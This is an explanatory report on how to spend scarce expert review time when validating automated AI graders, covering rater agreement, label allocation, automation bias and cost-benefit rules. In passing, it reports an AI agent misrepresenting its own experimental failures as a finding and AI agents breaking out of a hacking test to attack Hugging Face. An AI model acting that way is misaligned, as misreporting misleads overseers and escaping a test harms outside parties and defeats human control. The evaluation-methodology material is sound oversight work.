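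HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical conversations. An automated grader decides whether a model's reply meets each criterion, and the grader is checked against a separate set of physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed that set, 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases.

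Missing information was one of the few identifiable causes of disagreement. When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When only the medicine was uncertain, the rate was barely higher, at 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation, and the physicians' specialties and the wording of the criteria explain little more. Most of the splits could be slips or opinions about the particular case, and nobody can tell which without repeat gradings. For the doctors' model, grading 40 answers a second time would take 20 of the 200 expert hours.

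### How often professionals agree

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI hired professionals from 44 occupations to compare work from their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Both figures were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Experts may therefore agree less as models improve.

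Several newer evaluations report that their judges agree with experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another. *ICBCBench* (2026) compares financial research reports in pairs. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) checks such reports against thousands of separate criteria, as *PRBench* (2025) does with answers to legal and financial questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians grade a model's answers about real laboratory results. *FrontierFinance* (2026), another financial test, is an exception.

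| Evaluation | Measure | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Same preference | 71% | 66% |
| ICBCBench | Same preference | 71% | 73% |
| FinResearchBench II | Same verdict on a criterion | 81% | 85% |
| PRBench | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Zhao and colleagues | F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| FrontierFinance | Correlation of scores | 0.99 | 0.63 |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

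An automated judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another and still make many mistakes. Suppose each expert reaches the consensus verdict 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree on 74.5% of answers. A judge that reaches the consensus verdict 88% of the time agrees with a single expert on 76.6%, even though it gets about one answer in eight wrong. The judge's mistakes may also all be of one kind, whereas the experts' independent mistakes tend to cancel out across a panel.

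Zhao and colleagues' overall result obscures one such difference. Their judge did better than a typical physician on most kinds of criterion, but slightly worse at detecting critical errors, with an F1 of 0.906 against 0.930. The confidence interval is wide, but this is the category in which a weaker reviewer would matter most to the doctors' developer. In *FrontierFinance*, the graders applied a detailed rubric almost identically, so inconsistency among the experts can't explain the judge's much lower correlation. Without the rubric, that correlation fell to 0.20.

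The choice of reference label also changes how the judge compares with the experts. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items, with an F1 of 0.756. Against labels settled by a further review, the judge scored 0.851 and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898. The physicians had an advantage because their own verdicts went into those labels, so the judge was probably about as good as one physician and not clearly better. It would look much better than a physician if its 0.851 were compared with the 0.756 between the two physicians.

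Lawyers don't agree much more than doctors. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training rated how well descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act, with three rating each description. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.65, which the study calls too low for strong conclusions. Experts agree more when the questions are specific. The business experts in Arnal and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.52 when they checked an answer against a list of required points, compared with 0.29 when they gave it general marks for qualities such as reasoning.

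### More answers or more opinions per answer

The developer could use its 400 judgments to label 400 answers once each, or 200 answers twice. For estimating an average score, the arithmetic favours single labels. If each of n answers gets k labels from different experts,

variance of the average = (variance between answers + variance between experts on the same answer ÷ k) ÷ n

With a fixed budget of B = n × k labels, this becomes

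variance of the average = (k × variance between answers + variance between experts) ÷ B

which grows with k. Suppose two doctors would differ on 20% of the answers. The total variance of 0.16 then consists of 0.06 between answers and 0.10 between experts. The standard error is 2.0 points with one label per answer, 2.3 with two and 2.9 with four. A second label on the same answer averages out some of the experts' differences, but a label on a new answer does that too and also covers more of the model's work.

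Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, confirmed this for machine translation. Three professional translators had marked the errors in each of several thousand translations by 13 to 15 systems. Riley and colleagues sampled many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether, when one study found a significant difference between two systems, another ranked them in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. Two English–Chinese translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 across all the documents they both rated.

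Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that for a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 per item can work better than fewer. Their data came from people who had rated how toxic or offensive online comments were. Such questions may have no correct answer, so the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. If 30% of people find a comment offensive, a single rating gives almost no information about that percentage, while 100 ratings estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and ratings of other comments cannot replace them.

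Homan and colleagues simulated two models, one that reproduced the distribution of human ratings and one that deviated slightly from it, and tested whether a study could tell them apart. Each extra human rating came with an extra response from each model, so human ratings alone don't explain the whole gain in telling the models apart.

For both results, Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but a lenient rater is lenient on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept each person's ratings together when they resampled data on 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. For a metric that compares the spread of ratings, the adequate design with the fewest total ratings then needed 100 ratings per conversation, up from 40. On a set of toxic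 comments, one rating per comment still required the fewest total ratings for measuring accuracy against the most common label, but that total rose from 500 to 2,500 once the analysis allowed for raters' habits.

How many experts should judge each answer depends more on the metric than on the field. A developer who wants an average score or a ranking of models should have experts label as many answers as possible, once each. One who wants to know what share of doctors would object to a particular answer needs many opinions on it, and shouldn't reduce them to a plurality vote or a mean that hides the disagreement.

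Rater habits also affect an average score, even when they look minor. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, individual physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 points in how often a physician says "met". If only four such physicians shared the developer's 400 answers, their habits would add an error of 3.3 points to the average, more than the 2.0 points from sampling the answers. With 20 physicians, it would be 1.5 points. Dividing the answers among more physicians reduces this error without requiring any answer to be labelled twice.

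Most of this error cancels when comparing models if one expert grades every model's answer to the same question. In Riley and colleagues' study, the English–German rankings were roughly twice as stable with this rule as without it. In Arnal and colleagues' study, the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ranked six models almost identically. But Riley and colleagues looked only at rankings by experienced professionals, so their advice may not suit untrained raters or an evaluation that needs an accurate absolute score.

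### Double review and adjudication

Single labels are a poor choice when each label has to be right, for example when the labels will be used to decide whether a judge passes validation. The usual safeguard is independent double review, in which two experts grade the answer without seeing each other's verdicts. A third person or a discussion then settles any disagreement, which is called adjudication.

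Hisada and colleagues used expert judgment both to check their test and to grade answers. A specialist first edited the criteria for each case. Two physicians who had not worked on that case then reviewed each criterion without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. They also graded one answer against each criterion. A group that included physicians resolved the differences.

Having two experts grade every answer took Arnal and colleagues around five hours per expert for the six answers to each question, or more than 4,000 hours in total. If the developer's doctors differed as often as the physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, about a quarter of the answers would need a third half-hour of expert time. The developer's 200 hours would then cover 178 answers instead of 400, and the standard error of the overall score would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 points.

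Getting a second opinion only where the first expert and the judge differ would take less expert time. With the 5% slip rate from the start of this section, that would be about 56 of 400 answers, or 28 extra hours. If the second expert settled each one correctly, the judge's apparent false-accept rate would fall from 41% to about 29%. That figure would be slightly too low, because wrong labels that match the judge's verdict would not be rechecked. Rechecking a small random sample of the undisputed answers would show how common such labels are. The second expert shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge.

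Adjudication is less useful when experts hold different opinions, because it replaces a real disagreement with a single verdict. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend keeping the individual labels in that case. The evaluator scores the judge against each expert separately and averages the scores. The judge is then penalized more for accepting an answer that nine in ten experts would reject than for accepting one that six in ten would reject, whereas scoring against the majority vote penalizes both mistakes equally.

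When a question has a factual answer, Resnick and colleagues advise checking it directly where possible, for instance by looking up a drug's maximum dose instead of polling doctors. A larger panel isn't always a good substitute. They prove that scoring against three raters can rank two systems in the wrong order even when scoring against one rater ranks them correctly. This can happen when raters share a misconception.

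### How review gets worse in practice

Experts who do well in a short test may do worse in routine work. Most of the good experiments on this come from medicine, where the tasks have much in common with those in AI evaluation.

People miss more errors when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

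As the doctors' model improves, its reviewers become more like radiologists in routine screening. This also makes a clean audit less reassuring. Finding no lethal advice in 400 random answers rules out a rate above 0.75% only if the experts would have noticed every case. If they miss 30% of cases, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

Reviewers also lean towards a machine's verdict if they see it first, which psychologists call automation bias. In a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice one group received on three of the cases. That group scored 73% and the other group 85%, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered its mistakes.

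The effect on a validation study could be much larger than the effect on the doctors' own scores. Suppose the developer's experts see the judge's verdict and agree with half of its mistakes. They would mark as correct 300 of the 600 wrong answers that the judge accepted, and mark as wrong 200 of the 400 correct answers that it rejected. The judge's false-accept rate would appear to be 16% when it is actually 30%, and a judge that should be in doubt would easily pass validation.

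Long sessions also make experts less accurate, though the measured effect is smaller. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their ability to tell broken bones from sound ones, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Reading novel-length transcripts from AI agents may be more tiring than reading X-rays, but no comparable experiment seems to exist.

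Some reviewers pass their work to an AI. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Specialists may behave better, but one who grades long answers at home faces the same temptation, and the evaluator would have trouble noticing. The evaluator would then be paying specialist rates for another model's verdict, which would probably share many of the AI judge's mistakes.

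### Protecting the labels

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the judge's verdict until the expert has recorded their own, which requires no extra resources. The expert also shouldn't learn why an answer was escalated, because knowing that the judge had low confidence or that two judges disagreed is also a hint.

The developer can find out how many errors reviewers miss by planting answers it knows are wrong among the real ones. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors would overlook three or more of ten planted ones about 62% of the time, while a careful reviewer who misses 10% would do so about 7% of the time. Ten planted answers can therefore give a reasonable warning that a reviewer may be missing too many errors, but they are too few to justify dismissing anyone. They would take up 20 hours of a four-person team's time, a tenth of the budget. The planted answers must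 look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them, and the developer has to leave them out of the model's score.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may itself keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that, in laboratory search tasks, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay vigilant when targets became rare again. A practice round of known errors at the start of each session would be an easy way to copy this, though nobody appears to have tested it on people who review AI outputs.

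The evidence doesn't support any particular limit on session length. A developer can at least put the answers in random order, so that tired reviewers don't all grade the same model, and compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch early and late in a session. Rules and small obstacles somewhat reduce the use of AI. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use language models and made copying text harder, use fell by about half, but a substantial share still used them.

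AI help can make reviewers more accurate, so banning it altogether has a drawback. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by other models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Hisada and colleagues' specialists also seem to have used AI drafts with some care. They adopted the drafts for 81% of the criteria, and reviewers who didn't know the source later objected to 5% of those, compared with 14% of the criteria that the specialists had left as plain translations.

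Showing experts the AI's opinion after they give their own, rather than before, may reduce accuracy only slightly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians diagnose difficult cases. They scored 75% with ordinary reference materials, 85% when they saw an AI's opinion first, and 82% when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders could be chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so the clinicians would have done at least as well by copying it. When experts' labels are used to check an automated judge, such help can make the labels more accurate but less useful for finding the judge's mistakes, because the remaining errors are the ones that the AI and the expert share.

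Whether the expert gets AI help should therefore depend on what the label is for. To correct an answer that doctors will read, the developer needs the most accurate verdict, whoever contributed to it. To estimate the judge's error rates, the developer needs labels that don't depend on the judge or on a similar model. One review can provide both if the expert first records a verdict alone, then reads an AI's critique and may change the verdict. The developer uses the first verdict to estimate error rates and the second to correct the answer.

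If the machine's critique leads experts to reverse many of their first verdicts, they are either correcting their own mistakes or deferring to the machine. A second expert can find out which by judging the disputed answers without seeing the critique.

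## High-stakes items and the division of the expert budget

An expert adds little by checking an answer whose errors would hardly matter, even if the expert catches all of them. Of the four uses for the developer's 400 judgments, only the review of high-stakes items takes into account how much harm an error would do. To choose those items, the developer has to weigh likely but minor mistakes against unlikely but grave ones.

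### When a review is worth its cost

An evaluator can make the comparison by calculating expected losses. It should send an item to an expert when

chance that the judge is wrong × chance that the expert catches the error × loss if the error stands > cost of the review

Suppose the answers the judge accepts go into a reference work for doctors. An expert review takes half an hour and costs $250. The experts catch 80% of the judge's errors, a figure the developer can estimate by planting known errors.

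Suppose the judge has a 20% chance of being wrong about one answer, but a mistake would cost only $500, perhaps because the doctor would notice it after an unnecessary test. The expected gain from a review is 0.20 × 0.80 × $500 = $80, which is less than the review costs, so the developer should skip it. The judge has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong about another answer, but a mistake would cost $1 million. The expected gain from reviewing that answer is 0.005 × 0.80 × $1,000,000 = $4,000, or 16 times the cost of the review. If the developer escalated the most doubtful items, the expert would review the first answer instead of the second.

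The developer can also calculate the smallest loss that would justify a review. The first three rows use the error rates of the doubt groups in the running example.

| Verdict | Chance that it is wrong | Smallest loss that justifies a $250 review |
|---|---|---|
| High doubt | 30% | $1,040 |
| Moderate doubt | 13% | $2,340 |
| Low doubt | 5% | $6,250 |
| The $1 million answer | 0.5% | $62,500 |

All this assumes that someone acts on individual answers. When the outputs are test answers that no doctor will read, a single verdict matters only if it could change the decision based on the test. This might happen in a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

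The formula also leaves out the correct verdicts that experts overturn by mistake. If experts overturn 5% of correct verdicts, then on items like the $1 million answer they will overturn about twelve correct verdicts for every error they catch. If each mistake only keeps a good answer out of the reference work, at a cost of perhaps $100, this reduces the $4,000 gain by about $5. But if withholding a correct answer did as much harm as publishing a wrong one, the expected harm would be almost $50,000. Requiring a second, independent expert to agree before anyone overturns the verdict would cut that harm to about $2,500 and the gain to $3,200, so the review would be worthwhile again.

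When expert hours are scarcer than money, the evaluator should rank items by expected gain per hour. An agent's transcript that takes ten hours to read and has an expected gain of $20,000 ranks below the $1 million answer, which takes half an hour.

When a mistake by the judge would cause a very large loss, its track record hardly affects whether an expert should review the answer. If the loss would be $1 million, a review is worth paying for when the judge has more than about a 0.03% chance of being wrong. To show that the judge's error rate on such answers is lower than that, experts would have to check about 9,600 of them without finding a mistake, which would cost $2.4 million. It is simpler to have experts review every such answer.

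### Losses without a price, and stakes that appear late

Many harms have no agreed price, but an approximate one is often enough. Suppose the judge has accepted 200 answers about drug doses for children, and eight of them (4%) are wrong. A review is then worth its cost if a wrong dose would cost more than about $7,800. A developer that refuses to put a price on harm to a child can still agree that the harm would cost more than that.

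The formula doesn't work for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. One example is the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the independent evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that it is hard to put confident limits on it even for the next few months. If the possible loss is practically unlimited, the expected gain from almost any review justifies the expert time it takes, so the formula can neither rank the reviews nor show when to stop. Somebody has to set the number of review hours as a matter of policy. Cotra would have outside experts prioritize producing new evidence about the risk over verifying companies' safety claims, which are often too imprecise to confirm or refute.

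The stakes may also become clear only during the review. An answer about headache tablets may look harmless until the expert notices that the patient takes a blood thinner. The developer can ask a model to tag high-stakes answers, but the model will miss some. Suppose 240 of the accepted answers are high-stakes and the model tags 200 of them. The other 40 are among 8,000 untagged answers, and a random sample of 400 of those would contain only two on average. That is too few to estimate how many the model misses, let alone to find most of them.

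A better approach might be to have the model tag too many answers and let an expert sort them quickly. If it tagged 600, including 230 of the 240 serious ones, an expert who took two minutes per answer could pick those out in 20 hours. That would use a tenth of the developer's budget before any full review began, so it makes sense only when the missed answers could do great harm.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

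The best trial of tiered human review is MASAI, which took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Screening is a useful comparison because errors are rare and serious, and radiologists' time is limited. The trial randomly assigned women to standard reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also advised the radiologists as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

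The researchers published three main analyses, which cover different groups of women and different outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for more tests, compared with 2.0% under standard reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

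*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later results. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If every reading counts equally, that reduction means about one examination in eight went to two readers.

Screening can pick up tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer were missed. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was at least about as good as standard reading. The share of all cancers that screening caught rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The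 Swedish programme thus cut its readings by nearly half with no sign that it missed more cancers.

The result is encouraging for tiered review, but it gives only limited support for using it to evaluate AI models. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, whereas the doctors' developer has the budget for experts to read only 4% of its answers. The trial compared one reader with two, so it provides no evidence about leaving items to the AI alone. And because the software both chose the number of readers and advised them, the trial cannot separate how much of the extra detection came from the tiers and how much from the advice.

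The score also measured only how likely cancer was. This works reasonably well in screening, where missing almost any cancer is serious. Among the doctors' answers, one error may do a thousand times as much harm as another, so the developer would need to estimate the stakes separately.

Even in screening, the score left many of the hardest cases in the lower tier. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, only about 45% of the interval cancers had received a score of 10, so under the Swedish rule more than half would have gone to a single reader. The older of the two software versions it compared gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. So an update can change which cases get a second reader even if the cut-off stays the same, and developers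 update AI judges far more often than hospitals replace screening software.

Missed cancers are eventually discovered, which gives screening programmes an advantage that evaluators of AI mostly lack. A doctor who follows an AI's wrong answer may never trace the harm back to it.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design that may suit judge validation better. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The design does not reduce the number of first readings, but it keeps the human verdicts independent of the AI's.

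### How evaluators spend experts on important questions

For some important questions, evaluators use only human graders instead of a judge. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

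In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

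In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the data might well have accepted it. The grader had to know how such experiments go wrong to spot the mistake.

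Hand grading 11 tasks gives detailed but imprecise results. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 6 points, and a 17-point gap would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be borderline. The grades also reflect a single employer's standard, so another organisation might rank the models differently.

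The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, also uses people to judge every piece of work against what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Human grading is especially valuable when success is this rare. With an automated judge that accepted 95% of good work and 5% of bad work, the original 2.5% would have come out above 7%, because nearly all the work was bad and 5% of it would have passed.

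Expert time is even scarcer after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Just to read all the transcripts, each of them would have had to read about 72 a day, all extremely long.

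The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free. At an oncologist's rate of $500 an hour, that would buy 800 hours of expert time. The investigators spent 18 person-days on site, or about 144 hours, which would cost $72,000 at the same rate. Counting the time they spent on the analysis elsewhere would narrow the gap, but the usual assumption that machine verdicts cost almost nothing is wrong for work like this.

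The investigators also used random samples for particular questions. To learn how much influence one coordinating agent had, they drew 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks traceable to it. This puts the true share between about 17% and 48%, a wide range but enough to show that the coordinator mattered.

METR has also reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report at very different depths. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it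 plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether models have crossed such a threshold deserves far more expert time than any single verdict, because the answer can change how a company treats all its models.

What outside experts can examine depends on the developer as well as on their own priorities. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so the different depth of the two reviews doesn't show that METR considered misalignment less important.

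Developers also decide how much to publish about their own checks. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards (documents that describe a new model and its tests) and risk reports, but generally find too little practical detail in them. Useful details about human review would include how many outputs or transcripts people read, how they chose them, and how often they overturned an automated verdict. An outsider could at least use those figures to calculate how large a problem the reviewers might have missed.

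### Two ways to divide 400 judgments

The developer of the doctors' model can now compare complete plans for using the 400 expert judgments. A single random sample can serve as both the audit and the validation study, so there are three groups of answers to choose from: random answers from the whole set, the 600 high-doubt answers that the judge accepted, and the 200 accepted answers about children's doses. We assume that the experts are always right and that none of the dose answers is in the high-doubt group. The small overlap between the random sample and the other two groups doesn't matter here.

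| | Plan A: mostly measurement | Plan B: mostly correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers (audit and validation) | 280 | 100 |
| Doubtful answers that the judge accepted | 60 | 100 |
| Accepted answers about children's doses | 60 | 200 |
| Standard error of the share correct | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of the false-accept rate | 6 points | 10 points |
| Chance that the random sample includes the hidden fault | 76% | 40% |
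| Wrong acceptances corrected, on average | 31 | 34 |
| Wrong doses among them | 2.4 | 8 |

(The standard errors use only the random answers, with prediction-powered inference for the share correct. The hidden fault is the one shared by 50 wrongly accepted answers.)

The plans correct almost the same number of wrong acceptances, but Plan B finds all eight wrong doses, while Plan A usually leaves five or six in the reference work. If a wrong dose costs $50,000 and any other wrong acceptance costs $2,000, Plan A prevents losses of about $178,000 and Plan B about $452,000.

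In exchange, Plan B measures the model and the judge much less precisely. Its 95% margin for the share correct is 5.8 points instead of 3.5, and the judge's false-accept rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the true share correct is 80% and the release bar is 81%, neither plan can determine whether the model meets the bar. If the bar is 75%, Plan A has about an 80% chance of showing that the model is above it, and Plan B only about 40%. Ignoring its better chance of finding the hidden fault, Plan A is the better choice only if narrowing the margin by one point is worth more than about $119,000.

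### Equal marginal value

A developer can start with any division of the expert budget and keep moving judgments from the use where the last one adds least to the use where another would add most. When no move helps any more, the last judgment in each use adds about the same value, unless one use has run out of answers to review. Economists call this equal marginal value.

In the example, reviewing a dose answer is worth 0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000 on average, and this value stays the same until the experts have read all 200. Reviewing a doubtful answer is worth 0.20 × $2,000 = $400. Reviewing a random answer is worth only 0.06 × $2,000 = $120 in corrections, but it also makes the estimate more precise. The gain in precision shrinks quickly as the sample grows. If the developer would pay $20,000 to narrow the margin by one point, the next random label is worth about $700 in total when it already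 has 100, but only about $240 when it has 280.

The developer should therefore review all 200 dose answers, then add random labels until another one would be worth no more than the $400 gained by reviewing a doubtful answer. This takes about 160 random labels, which leaves 40 judgments for doubtful answers. The last judgment is worth about $400 and costs $250, so the developer would gain from buying more expert time if any were available.

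The $20,000 for precision is the weakest figure in this calculation. Few developers could state their own figure, but they can test whether a different one would change the plan. At $2,000 per point, a developer would use only about 35 judgments on randomly chosen answers and have 165 left for doubtful ones.

### A minimum share for random audits

Thirty-five random labels would be too few, whatever the developer is willing to pay for precision. They would include only about seven incorrect answers, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the judge's false-accept rate. The sample would have a 16% chance of including the hidden fault. If the experts found no failures of some other kind in it, the developer could rule out only rates above about 8% for that kind of failure.

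The calculation undervalues random labels because it can't account for failures that nobody has thought of. It also treats the error rates of 4%, 20% and 6% as fixed, but the developer can learn how well its doubt scores and stakes tags work across the whole set only by checking random answers. If the developer moves those labels elsewhere, it will eventually be using old estimates to divide the budget.

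A sensible safeguard is to reserve a minimum number of random labels before the review starts. The developer can derive this number from the highest rate of serious failure it is willing to miss. By the rule of three, it needs about 100 random labels without a failure to rule out rates above 3%, and about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. The active sampling that Baumann and colleagues tested chose 10% of the sample at random. With a budget of 400, that would be 40 labels, which could rule out only rates above about 7%. A fixed percentage therefore suits large budgets better than small ones.

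The reserved labels can also lead to the most productive reviews. If an expert notes that a randomly chosen answer relies on the withdrawn guideline, the developer can have a model search all the accepted answers for the same guideline. If the search found 80 answers, including 45 of the 50 with the fault, more than half of the experts' reviews would correct an error, compared with one in five for the doubtful answers. The developer can follow such a lead only if it has kept some expert judgments in reserve.

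### Changing the plan after a pilot

The developer won't know the error rates at the start, so it shouldn't commit all 400 judgments at once. It could begin with 100, for example 40 random answers, 30 doubtful ones and 30 about doses, and then decide how to use the rest.

Suppose the experts find one error among the 30 doubtful answers, where the developer expected six. If the true error rate were 20%, they would find one or no errors only about 1% of the time. At an error rate of around 3%, judging a doubtful answer is worth less than $70, and the developer should use those judgments for randomly chosen answers instead.

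If the experts find no errors among the 30 dose answers, however, the plan should stay the same, because this would happen almost 30% of the time even with a true error rate of 4%. Reviewing dose answers is better than reviewing doubtful ones at the expected $400 as long as more than 0.8% of the dose answers are wrong, and the experts would have to read most of the 200 to rule that out. Small pilots are useful for judging common errors with modest costs, but they provide little evidence about rare errors with large costs.

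A pilot can also understate a group's error rate by chance. If the developer then stops reviewing that group, nobody will discover the mistake. The minimum random share limits this risk because it still includes answers from that group. The developer also has to record how it chose each answer so that it can weight the labels later.

Evaluators already change their plans in similar ways. Wijk and colleagues expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They returned once to run more experiments and clarify how the company had put the data together, and again because they had noted in their second report that the data were incomplete. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI removed a simple charting task from its hand-graded test after Claude Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Its graders can spend that time on tasks where the models still fail. Occasional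 random checks would show whether the model still makes charts as well after an update.

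## Demand for qualified reviewers and the limits of supply

The developer in the doctors example could buy its 200 hours of expert time whenever it needed them, but a real evaluator has to find people who are qualified, available and independent of the company they review. Because of new laws and commitments, many more organisations will soon be looking for such people at the same time.

### Where the demand comes from

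Reviewers already have more to read than they can manage. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face attack often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Reading one transcript of that length would use a quarter of the hours the developer budgeted for its doctors.

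Reviewers would still be needed even if companies published more about their safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many of the important details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgment to interpret. Other industries handle this with independent auditors, who read private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to copy this arrangement.

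| Source of demand | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Yearly audits, plus risk evaluations about every four months | In negotiation; lapses after January 5 |
| FRONTIER Act in the US House | Audits of the largest developers' risk practices | Introduced; unlikely to pass in this Congress |
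| White House Accord | An external auditor at each of six companies by December 31 | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Long-term access inside a company, much like an employee's | Anthropic committed to it in September |

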